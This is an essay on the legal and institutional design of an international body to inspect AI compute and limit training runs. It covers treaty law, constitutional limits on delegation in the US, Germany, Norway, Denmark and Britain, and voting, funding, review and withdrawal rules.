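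In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that neither the International Court of Justice's ruling nor the president's memorandum bound Texas. The United States had an international obligation to comply with the ruling, but a treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it or the treaty itself shows that it was meant to be "self-executing", in which case courts apply it directly. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, which the majority read as a commitment to future political action. The Charter's remedy for non-compliance is referral to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

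Only Congress can turn a treaty of this kind into domestic law, so the majority held that the president could not use the treaty to override state law. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, so the United States failed to meet an obligation that everyone agreed it had.

McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, interprets the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* as requiring lawmakers to state clearly when they want an international body's decisions to bind under domestic law. The ruling does not prevent Congress from making such decisions binding. The Court noted that a promise to accept the result of an international case can be a treaty obligation like any other, as long as it is consistent with the Constitution.

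*Medellín* concerned a judgment in a single dispute. A body that regulates AI would also adopt general rules after its treaty was in force, and the closest American precedent for such rules is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The case arose under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005. They allowed exemptions for "critical uses", which they would agree on at later meetings.

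The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes for 2005. The members failed to agree in November 2003, but the following March they approved 8,942 tonnes, with up to 7,659 from new production and the rest from existing stocks. They also said that countries should take account of available stocks and keep use to the minimum feasible. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full 7,659 tonnes of new production. American stocks appeared to be at least as large as the whole exemption, so the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. It argued that the EPA had violated the members' decisions and therefore the Clean Air Act, which requires exemptions to be consistent with the Protocol.

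The D.C. Circuit ruled against the group because the decisions were not "law" that an American court could enforce. If they were law, the judges reasoned, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. Either would raise serious constitutional questions, which the judges avoided by reading the Protocol as a continuing political commitment. On their reading, it contained an agreement to agree, and the later decisions filled a gap in the treaty without interpreting any ambiguous words. The judges compared the arrangement to a fuel-saving treaty whose members later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, which nobody would think binds American drivers.

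The ruling is narrow. It did not strike down the delegation, and the executive remained free to follow the decisions. It also did not settle the status of the Protocol's "adjustments", which change its limits without new ratification. Congress had included those adjustments in its definition of the Protocol, and both sides agreed that the critical-use decisions were not adjustments. When the 1997 adjustment set the final date for methyl bromide, Congress still passed its own amendment, tied to the treaty's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998. Later changes to the treaty's schedule would therefore not automatically alter the domestic duty.

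### Foreign inspectors and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the government normally needs a warrant to search private business premises without consent. A treaty cannot remove that protection. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress therefore had to reconcile international inspections with the rights of plant owners. The procedure it enacted in 1998 is in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*:

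1. The US government asks the owner or operator for consent, which they may refuse for any reason or none.
2. If they refuse a routine inspection, the government applies for an administrative warrant. The judge must issue it promptly if a sworn statement shows, among other things, that the site is subject to routine inspection and that the inspectors chose it under the treaty's procedures. Nobody has to suspect the owner of wrongdoing.
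3. If they refuse a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects cheating, the government needs a criminal search warrant. It must show probable cause and describe the place and the things to be searched.

This follows the Supreme Court's approach to domestic inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), it required warrants for workplace safety inspections but accepted a neutral inspection plan in place of evidence against a particular business. For some lower-risk chemical plants, the treaty's staff choose sites at random using weighted criteria, which protects owners from being singled out.

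Congress added other limits. American officials accompany the inspectors, and most sites can have only one routine inspection a year. Inspectors may not examine research, pricing or personnel data unless the treaty requires it. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections* also makes an exception for plants that have their own inspection agreements. But wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is unlawful.

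Some of these limits protect the government more than the owner. The president may refuse any inspection that could threaten national security, and no sample may leave the country for analysis. The treaty gives members no such general right to refuse a challenge inspection. A judge may also find that another country's suspicion, perhaps based on secret intelligence, does not amount to probable cause. The United States could then have an international duty to admit inspectors but no constitutional way to make the owner let them in.

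Routine visits to private AI data centres could follow the same model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections to locate chips could begin immediately but depend on access to the buildings. Congress could require operators to register large clusters and have a court approve visits chosen under a neutral plan. It would also have to make false declarations or unlicensed training an offence. Otherwise a judge could not find probable cause for a challenge inspection, because the suspected conduct would not violate American law.

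Unlike the owner of a chemical plant, the company that owns a data centre often does not own the work done inside it. Amazon's consent might let inspectors count chips in an Amazon building, but it would not necessarily let them examine a customer's model. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, concludes that records such as the amount of compute a customer bought probably fall outside the Fourth Amendment, because the customer has shared them with the provider for ordinary business purposes. Training data that a customer has encrypted is probably protected. No court has settled either point for AI.

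Whether a reporting law is constitutional also depends on how the provider obtains the information. Federal courts have held that online services do not become agents of the government merely because they must report child abuse images they already know about. A law that made cloud companies search their customers' files would be more vulnerable to challenge. Lu also argues that forcing providers to write decryption tools would compel speech in violation of the First Amendment. This claim is more ambitious because it treats writing security software as expression. A treaty could avoid both disputes, at least at first, if operators had to report only how many chips ran and for how long, and not what the customer was training.

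### Germany's conditions

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, expressly permits delegation. Article 24 lets parliament transfer sovereign powers to an international institution by ordinary federal law. Transfers to the European Union fall under Article 23, which also requires the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. A transfer that changes the substance of the Basic Law needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers. No majority can change certain principles, including human dignity and democracy.

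The Federal Constitutional Court has developed limits on these transfers over five decades. In 1974, in a case known as *Solange I* (*solange* means "as long as"), it decided to review European law against German fundamental rights as long as Europe lacked comparable protection. In *Solange II*, in 1986, it found that the protection had become adequate and stopped such reviews for as long as that remained true. The court's trust in an international body thus depends on how well that body protects rights. An AI agency with no court or appeal procedure would struggle to earn that trust.

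In its 2009 *Lisbon* judgment, the court found a treaty expanding the EU's powers compatible with the Basic Law but held up ratification until the German parliament had strengthened its own role. Some of the treaty's clauses let European governments change voting rules or extend the EU's powers without a new treaty. The court required parliament to approve such steps beforehand, in most cases by statute. It also held that Germany may not authorize an international body to determine the extent of its own powers.

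In May 2020 the court went further and held that the European Central Bank (ECB) had exceeded its powers by buying government bonds without showing that it had weighed the economic side effects. The EU's top court had already approved the programme, but the German judges refused to follow that ruling because they considered its reasoning untenable. They barred the German central bank from taking part after three months unless the ECB provided a proper justification. The ECB supplied documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued.

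The German ruling shows that a treaty cannot guarantee an international court the last word, because a national court may still ask whether the international body stayed within its mandate. The precedent is fairly moderate, since the judges asked for reasons and allowed time to supply them. An AI body would be in a stronger position if it explained why it had lowered a limit and how this would affect research and industry.

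Even the choice between Articles 23 and 24 of the Basic Law can decide whether Germany joins an international body. In February 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court annulled Germany's approval of a European patent court because the approval needed two-thirds of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and only about 35 members had been present for the vote. The patent court was not an EU institution, but it was tied closely enough to EU law for Article 23 to apply. An AI inspectorate that relied on the EU's AI legislation might face the same requirement.

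### Special majorities in Norway and Denmark

Norway's constitution has a separate procedure for giving an international body powers that normally belong to national authorities. Under Article 115 of *The Constitution of the Kingdom of Norway* (Storting, 2023), the Storting, Norway's parliament, can consent by a three-quarters majority with at least two-thirds of its 169 members present. That takes 127 votes if everyone attends and 85 if only the minimum of 113 do. The powers must lie within a defined field and can never include the power to change the constitution.

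This procedure does not apply to organisations whose decisions bind Norway only under international law, for which an ordinary majority is enough. Parliament also uses an ordinary majority when it judges that a transfer of power is only slightly intrusive, although the constitution's text does not mention this exception. In 2023 the Norwegian Supreme Court upheld this practice in a case about EU energy regulation. A body that could order a Norwegian company to stop training a model would probably be too intrusive for the exception.

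Denmark sets a higher threshold, requiring five-sixths of all members of parliament (150 of 179) to approve a delegation under section 20 of its constitution. If a bill wins an ordinary majority but falls short of five-sixths, the government can put it to a referendum. Voters reject the bill only if a majority of those voting, amounting to at least 30 percent of the electorate, vote against it. In 1992 they rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, by 50.7 to 49.3 percent. In 2014 they approved joining the Unified Patent Court, which later faced a constitutional challenge in Germany. Danish legislators must also specify what they are delegating, and the Danish Supreme Court held in 1998 that they may not leave an international organisation to define its own powers.

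The Norwegian and Danish rules distinguish between decisions that bind only governments and decisions that apply directly to people or companies. Negotiators can therefore avoid the special majorities by giving an international body no direct power over people or companies, which also lets each government refuse to carry out the body's decisions.

In Britain, which has no codified constitution, ministers can ratify a treaty after laying it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, though the House of Commons can repeatedly vote to delay ratification. No treaty changes domestic law until Parliament legislates. Ministers could therefore commit Britain to an AI body without winning a vote, but they could not impose its rules on a British company without statutory authority.

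### *Kadi* and orders against named people

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was on the Security Council's terrorism blacklist. The EU froze his assets through its own regulation, and nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing.

In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the regulation freezing Kadi's assets, as it applied to him. A lower court had refused a full review because UN members must put their duties to the Security Council above other treaties. The Court of Justice answered that it was reviewing an EU measure, not the Council's resolution, and that every EU measure must respect fundamental rights. It found that the regulation had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property. The court kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. In 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson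 to examine requests for removal from the sanctions list.

If the EU carried out an international order to halt one company's model without giving the company reasons and a chance to reply, EU courts could annul the EU's measure, whatever the treaty required. That would leave the EU in breach of the treaty. An urgent order could take effect before the hearing, as an asset freeze must so that the target has no time to move the assets, but the company would still need a prompt hearing afterwards. *Kadi* bears less on general limits that apply to every developer, because such limits do not involve an accusation against anyone.

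### Hathaway's reply to the sovereignty objection

Like Keohane and colleagues, Hathaway treats delegation as a way of exercising sovereignty, because a state's own lawmakers agree to be bound and the state can usually take the authority back. Hathaway replies that critics who see delegation as a loss of sovereignty overlook this consent. The United States can leave the World Trade Organization, for example, so Hathaway thinks it wrong to say that the country has lost any meaningful sovereignty by joining.

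Hathaway accepts that consent does not remove every difficulty. The officials who approve a treaty may lack the power to pass the same policy as domestic law, and they may use the treaty to avoid a vote they would lose. Governments also bind their successors. Hathaway counts 261 entirely new constitutions since 1960 among 187 states, so some states have inherited commitments from a very different political system. Withdrawal clauses reduce this problem, as do rules like the American one, under which a later act of Congress prevails over an earlier treaty in American courts. Such an act does not release the country from its duties to other states.

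The reply is a good answer to the claim that delegation is inherently unconstitutional, but it helps less when a legislature objects to one particular decision. As Ginsburg notes, leaving is all or nothing. A country that disliked a new limit on training might have to give up inspections of every other member to escape it. The country could stay and pass a statute rejecting the limit at home, but it would then be in open breach.

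### A compute threshold that changes within 90 days

Suppose a treaty requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ operations. Its council can lower this threshold by majority vote, and the new threshold binds every member after 90 days, including those that voted against it. Members cannot opt out by objecting, as they could under tacit acceptance. The council now votes to lower the threshold to 10²⁴.

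The constitutions of the five countries above would probably all allow them to join the council. The approval each country would need depends on whether the council's decisions bind only the state or also apply directly to companies.

| Country | If decisions bind only the state | If decisions also bind companies directly |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Two-thirds of the Senate, or a majority in both houses | The same vote, in very clear terms, with a serious risk of a constitutional challenge |
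| Germany | An ordinary federal law | A federal law under Article 24, or two-thirds of both chambers if Article 23 applies and the transfer changes the substance of the Basic Law |
| Norway | An ordinary majority | Three-quarters, with two-thirds of members present, unless the transfer is only slightly intrusive |
| Denmark | An ordinary majority | Five-sixths of all members, or an ordinary majority and a referendum |
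| Britain | No vote required, though the Commons can delay ratification | An act of Parliament to give the decisions effect |

In the United States, the methyl bromide case strongly suggests that the new number would not bind an American company if Congress had only approved the treaty in general terms. Congress could try to make it binding with a statute that prohibits unlicensed training above "the threshold in force under the treaty". Each council vote would then become American law, and a court could no longer avoid the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly. The outcome would be uncertain, because the Supreme Court has never decided that question.

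Congress would be safer letting an American agency set the threshold within stated limits, after considering the council's decision. Giving the agency the final say would answer much of the nondelegation objection, and a clear grant of power would address the major questions doctrine. But the agency could reject the council's decision. It would also normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments before issuing a rule, and 90 days is a short time for that. The United States might therefore miss the deadline even if everyone in the federal government supported the change.

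German judges would look at how much the law approving the treaty had settled. In 2001 the Constitutional Court held that the German government could agree to a new NATO strategy without a fresh vote in parliament, because the strategy stayed within the programme parliament had already approved. A council that could adjust one threshold, for stated safety reasons and within a fixed range, would have a good chance of passing the same test. If the council could lower the threshold without limit, it could eventually regulate university laboratories and small firms, and parliament would have approved a power whose extent it could not foresee.

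As EU members, Germany and Denmark might have to act through the EU. The EU already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it may have exclusive power to conclude treaties that affect this rule. The European Commission can change the threshold, but the change fails if the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months. This period is close to the 90 days in the example, but under the EU procedure elected representatives can stop the change before it takes effect.

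Writing a minimum threshold into the treaty would help in all these countries. The treaty could provide, for example, that the council may never set the threshold below 10²³ operations and must publish evidence that models of the newly covered size are dangerous. Legislators would then know the most power they were delegating, and judges would have a standard to apply. National laws could let a minister or agency adopt changes within that range quickly, without a new statute each time.

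Training runs already under way would need separate treatment. A company might lawfully begin a five-month run and learn on the ninetieth day that it needs a licence to finish. American and German courts would both take seriously a complaint that the law had changed partway through an expensive project. Exempting existing runs would avoid most of these lawsuits, but it would encourage developers to start large runs as soon as the council scheduled a vote.

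## Mandates, voting rules, review and withdrawal

A parliament that has approved an AI body still needs some control over it once it starts work. Governments can keep control in several ways, from writing a narrow mandate to reserving a right to leave. These controls all reduce the risk of abuse, but they also let governments interfere with findings they dislike. If Washington could overrule the inspectors, the inspectors would have trouble convincing Beijing that an American company was respecting a limit on training.

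### Agents and trustees

The principal-agent model predicts agency slack because the agent, here an international body, often knows more than its principals, the member states, and may want different things. In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues divide agency slack into shirking, in which an agent makes less effort than its principals want, and slippage, in which it moves policy towards its own preferences. An AI inspectorate would be shirking if its staff accepted a data centre's chip count without checking it. Slippage would occur if staff who favoured a pause in AI development reported doubtful cases as breaches.

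Governments can screen, monitor and punish an agent, but this takes money and effort even when the agent is honest. It can also leave the agent with much less freedom than its mandate suggests. Hawkins and colleagues cite the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could largely choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence. In practice they had little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for specific results.

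Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, looked for the conditions behind slack in 16 UN institutions. They inferred slack from the reactions of member states, such as hiring an outside evaluator, setting up an oversight committee, or cutting the budget or staff. Slack was associated with staffing rules that favoured the institution, combined with either wide access for outside groups or both extensive authority and a vague mandate.

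This measure is indirect, because governments also punish bodies for doing their jobs. It also hides disagreement among the principals. Heldt and colleagues cite UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, which admitted Palestine as a member in 2011. The US government saw this as slippage and stopped paying its contribution, but Russia and the African and Arab states had supported the admission. One member may see slack where a body has done what other members asked. An AI body with both American and Chinese members would face this problem constantly.

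The rival account begins with Majone's (1998) point in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* that no elected majority can bind the next one, so people have reason to doubt a government's promises. For instance, once a company has built a waterworks, which it cannot move, politicians may win votes by forcing prices below cost. Investors who expect this will not build. Some economic historians think this is why nearly thirty American states moved utility regulation from cities to state commissions between 1907 and 1922. Majone sees a similar temptation in environmental agreements, where national regulators may be lenient with domestic polluters if nobody supervises them. A government might be similarly lenient with its leading AI company.

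If governments delegate to make a promise believable, close control defeats the purpose. In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), Majone argues that an agent who had to follow politicians' directions "could not possibly enhance the commitment". Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, develops this into a separate category, the trustee. States choose trustees for their personal or professional reputation, let them use their own judgement, and empower them to act on behalf of a beneficiary. Threats to cut a trustee's budget or rewrite its mandate work less well, because its authority depends on resisting them and it may prefer punishment to giving in. Governments therefore try to persuade a trustee, or keep sensitive matters away from it.

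Alter also argues that the principal-agent model is hard to disprove. Some of its supporters have called the European Court of Justice a controlled agent because its judges serve short terms and need reappointment, while others have called it autonomous because governments can rewrite its rules only unanimously. When a court rules as governments wish, the judges may fear them or may agree with them about the law.

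Alter's trustees are international courts, whose judges can rely on a long professional tradition. AI inspectors would also need a professional reputation, because each side must believe what they report about the other, but they would have to build it. States can still constrain them. Franchino (2002) analysed 601 provisions of European Union legislation and found, surprisingly, that lawmakers generally attached more constraints when they delegated for credibility than when they delegated for efficiency. The kind of constraint probably matters more than the number. A duty to follow a published inspection method makes a finding more credible, but a minister's power to edit the finding destroys its credibility. A sensible division is to let staff establish the facts independently and let governments decide most of the consequences.

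### The mandate

With a narrow mandate, legislators can see which powers they are delegating and judges have clear limits to enforce. The UN Security Council can act whenever it finds a "threat to the peace", and Bradley and Kelley regard this vague phrase as one reason its authority is so extensive. A mandate to "count the chips in registered data centres" would leave an international body much less room to depart from what states intended than a mandate to "reduce risks from advanced AI".

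A precise mandate becomes a problem when the technology changes. Inspectors who may only count chips cannot respond if developers achieve the same results with far fewer of them. States will then want to widen the mandate, so the rule for changing it matters as much as the original wording. In June 2018, members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons body, passed a British-led proposal with the necessary two-thirds of the votes, creating a team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that an attempt to curb the new powers failed that November by 82 votes to 30, and that Russia and its allies then challenged the budget, which had always passed by consensus.

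Many democracies welcomed the new team. But the same rule would let two-thirds of an AI body's members extend its work from counting chips to examining models, even over the objections of a democracy whose parliament had approved only the counting. A treaty can prevent this by letting members update technical details by vote but requiring fresh national approval for any new kind of power.

### Money

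Member states often restrain an international body by controlling its budget. Bradley and Kelley describe how the United States withheld its UN dues in the 1990s until the organisation reformed. Heldt and colleagues report that member states froze the regular budget of the World Health Organization (WHO) after criticism of its performance in 1993. A government can use this method quickly and without leaving the body.

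It also gives the largest contributor influence that the voting rules may deny it. If the United States paid a third of an AI inspectorate's costs, the inspectors might hesitate to report an American company shortly before Congress voted on the contribution. States sometimes pay in advance to stop themselves from interfering, as Iran and the United States did for the tribunal that settles claims between them. Members of an AI body could pay for several years of inspections up front and still vote annually on new programmes. Capping each member's share would also help, though it might leave the body short of money if only the richest members are willing to pay.

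### The head of the body

Heldt and colleagues found that staffing rules that favoured the institution were nearly a necessary condition for slack. Choosing the head of the body is therefore one of the most effective controls. The IMF's executive board selects the managing director for a renewable five-year term. The prospect of renewal gives the director a reason to perform well, but also a reason not to offend the members with the most votes. A single, longer term would suit the head of an inspectorate better.

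A member state can also disable an institution by blocking appointments to it. Several US administrations accused the World Trade Organization's appeals court of exceeding its authority and blocked new judges. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new cases. An AI treaty could avoid this by keeping officials in office until their successors arrive and allowing a majority vote to fill posts if consensus fails.

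Removing the head of an international body needs a stricter rule than appointing one. In April 2002, after a campaign by the United States, OPCW members dismissed their director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later held that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but by then he had a successor. Members should be able to remove a head for misconduct or incapacity, but not for an unwelcome finding, because readers would then wonder whether fear of dismissal had influenced later findings.

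### Votes to act and votes to stop

At the IMF, voting power depends mainly on how much money each member commits. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025) puts the American share of votes at 16.49 percent. Major decisions need 85 percent, so the United States can block them even if all 190 other members agree.

A lower threshold removes that power. IMF (2016) lists several decisions that need only 70 percent of the votes, including the suspension of a member's voting rights. To block one of these, the United States needs allies with more than 13.51 percent. Forcing a member to withdraw takes 85 percent, so the other members cannot expel the United States. Amendments to the IMF's founding agreement need 85 percent of the votes and acceptance by three-fifths of the members, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of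 Agreement*. Three-fifths of the 191 members is 115, so 77 small states can block an amendment even if they have very few votes.

The OPCW's executive council has 41 members with one vote each. It usually works by consensus. When members disagree, most matters of substance require a two-thirds majority, and stopping a challenge inspection of a suspected state requires three-quarters (OPCW, *Executive Council*).

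| Decision | Needed to pass | Enough to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, major decision | 85 percent of votes | More than 15 percent, so the United States alone |
| IMF, decision with a 70 percent threshold | 70 percent of votes | More than 30 percent, so the United States and allies with over 13.51 percent |
| IMF, amendment | 85 percent of votes and 115 of 191 members | The United States alone, or any 77 members |
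| OPCW council, ordinary matter of substance | 28 of 41 members | Any 14 members |
| OPCW council, stopping a challenge inspection | 31 of 41 members | Any 11 members |

The last two rows of the table show one voting rule that helps a state keep inspectors out and one that makes this harder. If an AI inspectorate copied the OPCW council but needed a two-thirds vote to begin an inspection, a suspected state could avoid one if 14 members voted no, abstained or stayed away. Under the rule for challenge inspections, the visit goes ahead unless 31 members vote to stop it. The suspected state therefore needs three-quarters of the council to side with it openly, and members that avoid taking sides by not voting help the inspectors. The chemical weapons treaty also gives the council only 12 hours to decide and excludes the accuser and the accused from the vote.

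Letting an action proceed unless members vote to stop it makes sense when delay is dangerous and a mistake does limited harm. An unnecessary inspection wastes time and may expose some secrets, but a late one may take place after the site has been cleared. Lowering a training limit could shut down legitimate research in every member state, so it is safer to require a vote before acting.

Even a favourable voting rule does not help if nobody requests an inspection. After the United States and its allies fired missiles at Syria in April 2018, an arms control expert asked why Washington had not requested a challenge inspection if it knew so much about the sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) examines this question. Part of the difficulty is that a request requires one government to accuse another. AI inspectors should therefore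 be able to make most visits on a regular schedule or by random selection, so that a visit implies no suspicion.

High thresholds protect a democracy from being outvoted, but they protect every other member too. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites Leech's finding that the 85 percent rule severely limits the IMF's ability to decide. Leech also found that America's voting power, measured by an index, falls steeply as the threshold rises. America's veto can only block decisions. To pass anything at 85 percent, the United States needs another 68.51 percent of the vote from other members, and many combinations of them can refuse.

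A country's legislature can also hold the veto, rather than its government. In 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50 percent increase in members' core financial commitments. The change could not take effect without the United States, and by December 2025 Congress had not authorised it. A lending institution may be able to tolerate a two-year delay, but a limit on AI training could become useless if it took that long to update.

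Weighted votes also go out of date. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024, but its voting shares did not keep up. Many observers see this as one reason China created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4 percent of the votes. Shares based on computing power would go out of date much faster. Recalculating them every year would keep them accurate, but would also reward members for building the data centres the body is supposed to watch.

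### Reports to parliaments

National parliaments can influence an international body through their own governments. The US Congress can require reports on the IMF and the World Bank, withhold money, and direct by law how American representatives vote. The Senate confirms those representatives. These fairly strong powers are a good answer to the worry that delegation lets ministers escape oversight by their legislatures.

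But such powers only have an effect if parliaments use them. On 10 June 2026 the United States had no Senate-confirmed representative at either institution, and Treasury officials were filling in. Presidents had left some of the posts without an appointee for more than a decade.

Too much parliamentary influence is also risky. Majone (2000) warned that parliament's growing role was politicising the European Commission and making its commitments less credible. An AI body can reduce this risk if parliaments question its head and instruct their own governments' representatives, but never instruct the inspectors. Secrecy is a harder problem, because if only ministers may read the confidential part of a report, parliament has only a summary to work from. Each parliament would need a small committee with security clearance, and even its members could not explain everything they knew to voters.

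### Judges and ombudsmen

Judges rarely know enough to decide whether a model is dangerous, but they can catch a careless or dishonest decision. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes how American courts check whether an expert agency considered all the evidence and gave its real reasons at the time, instead of inventing better ones later. Caputo wants to apply this method to AI systems that help to govern, and it would work at least as well for an international agency run by people.

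Review and the duty to give reasons depend on each other. Majone noted in 1998 that English law then encouraged regulators to say little about their reasons, because courts could more easily review a decision that came with an explanation. A treaty should therefore require reasons for every decision and make any decision without them invalid.

An ombudsman is cheaper and usually faster than a court. An ombudsman with security clearance could read secret evidence and investigate a complaint within weeks, but would normally only recommend a remedy. That may be enough for a company that objects to how inspectors behaved, but a company ordered to stop work needs a tribunal that can cancel the order. The main drawback of review is delay, and the treaty has to specify whether an order stays in force during the case. Companies will sue to gain time if it lapses, while a wrongly accused company loses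 months it cannot recover if it stays in force, so the tribunal should have a short deadline.

### Expiry dates and emergency suspension

When a body's authority expires after a fixed term, such as five years, its supporters have to organise a majority to keep it, whereas members that dislike a permanent body have to organise one to change it. Bradley and Kelley mention the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, whose targets covered only a fixed period. On a small scale, Congress used the same idea in its 2021 instruction that American representatives press for an end to World Bank lending to China, which expires after seven years.

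A sunset clause is attractive for AI because any rule written today will probably fit the technology badly in a few years. It also protects legislators from permanently approving something they could not foresee. But a member whose agreement is necessary for renewal can demand concessions, and a developer could prepare a huge training run for the day after the rules end. Experienced inspectors, unsure whether they will still have jobs, may leave before then. Treaties can limit these problems by letting different powers expire on different terms. The authority to lower training limits might end unless members renew it, while inspections and record-keeping continue until members vote to stop them.

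Emergency suspension lets a member pause some of its duties without leaving. A government that discovered a spy in the inspectorate, for example, would want to stop sending it secrets immediately. But a member could also suspend its duties whenever they became inconvenient. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, repeats the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and to expand. A safer clause would require written reasons and end the suspension after perhaps 30 days unless the council extended it. The clause should let members suspend information sharing but not limits on training, since a month without those limits could be enough to do serious damage.

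### Leaving

Withdrawal is the last protection for a democracy that can no longer accept what an international body does. Its value depends on what else the state loses by leaving. Bradley and Kelley note that leaving the euro would disrupt a country's whole monetary policy, and leaving the European Court of Human Rights is difficult because it is tied to membership of the Council of Europe. If an AI treaty made access to advanced chips conditional on membership, leaving would be very hard for Norway and much easier for the United States, which designs many of those chips.

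In most areas of policy, a state that leaves an international body recovers roughly the freedom it had before. This is less true of AI. A member that has shared details of its models, data centres or security with other governments cannot take that information back. And if it has held back its own developers while a rival secretly carried on, it does not regain the lost time by leaving.

Arms control treaties usually require a short notice period before withdrawal. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must give 90 days' notice, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. If an AI treaty copied the 90 days and a forbidden training run took four months, a state that gave notice on 1 January could begin the run in early April and finish in early August, so other members would have about seven months' warning. But if the state had secretly started on 1 December, it would finish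 at about the time its withdrawal took effect. The notice would then give other members no useful warning unless inspectors kept working during the notice period and found the run.

A year's notice would give more warning, but it could trap an honest member. A government that learned in January that its rival was cheating would have to hold back its own companies until the following January. No single period suits both cases, which suggests separate rules for separate duties:

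- A member that gives notice stops receiving other members' confidential information on the same day, and may stop sending its own. Duties to keep existing secrets continue after it leaves.
- Inspections and limits on training continue for longer than a forbidden run would take, including preparation. If that is about six months, nine might be reasonable, and the council should review the figure as training methods change.
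- If inspectors find a serious breach, the other members may suspend the matching limits at once, without waiting for anyone's notice to expire.

The last rule makes it safer to join, but one finding could release every major developer at once and start the race that the treaty was meant to prevent. Governments could require a council vote before releasing everyone, though a member that feared for its security might not wait for the result. The rule also makes the inspectors' independence more important, because a government looking for an excuse to resume training would have a strong reason to press them for a finding.

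None of this recovers secrets already shared, so the best protection is to share fewer. The body should collect only what it needs to check a particular duty and leave the most sensitive material at the inspection site. A promise to delete files when a member withdraws is worth having, but nobody can prove that no copies remain.

Lost time is easier to limit in advance. It is roughly the time a violation goes undetected plus the time an honest member needs to restart its own work. With monthly inspections and two weeks to restart, a deceived member loses about six weeks. With annual inspections, it could lose more than a year. Frequent inspections would therefore protect a cautious democracy better than a quick exit, if inspectors can detect a hidden training run.

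## Sharing authority with non-democratic governments

Inspections protect a democracy only if they cover the countries it worries about, which for frontier AI means above all China. A body without China cannot visit Chinese data centres or limit what Chinese companies train. If China joins, a government that its own people cannot vote out gains a say over American, British or Norwegian companies, and Chinese nationals may be among the inspectors who visit them.

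### A body for democracies only

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed an agreement centered on the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with poorer members, and keep high-risk models and the chips needed to build them away from outsiders. They would apply common standards to companies through national law, as under jurisdictional certification. A member that ignored the standards could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

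O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, would admit most states willing to keep these commitments and leaves open whether they must be democracies. The case for admitting only democracies needs four premises, and each one meets an objection:

1. Democracies control the hardware. O'Keefe puts the share of the United States and its allies at more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. But their control is eroding. The Australian Institute of International Affairs notes that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips that the controls were meant to block.
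2. Shutting other states out of the hardware gives them a reason to comply. It also gives them a reason to build their own. O'Keefe concedes that if China manages this, the agreement would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted".
3. Democracies can trust one another to enforce the rules, because a free press and an opposition will expose a government that does not. Even so, O'Keefe warns that governments may go easy on their leading AI companies, or develop frontier systems themselves, for the sake of national security.
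4. Democracies can keep frontier AI among themselves. At present they are not trying to. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) describes how Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours. The American think tank CNAS (2025) advised Washington to keep developing data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards. A democracies-only inspectorate would need those monarchies' permission to enter the buildings.

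A group of democracies could still do useful work on models made by its members' companies, and it could start soon. Its only leverage over China would be the supply of chips, which China is working to replace.

### A body for every state

The argument for universal membership also has four premises:

1. The danger comes from any state that can build frontier models, whatever its constitution. This is true, but it shows only that the body needs China and a few others. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* draws that conclusion. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, and it would keep the number of parties small so that they could act quickly. Every other democracy would begin without a seat on the council.
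2. Governments accept limits only from a body in which they have a vote. Some accept them without one, as many countries outside the FATF have done with its standards. That kind of pressure works on countries that need access to larger markets, and probably much less on China.
3. A test of shared values excludes most of the world. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that 16 countries had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty on human rights and democracy. By July 2025 none of them came from the "Global Majority", roughly the countries outside the rich West, although five Latin American countries had helped to draft it. The objection is that a body without such a test may lose interest in safety.
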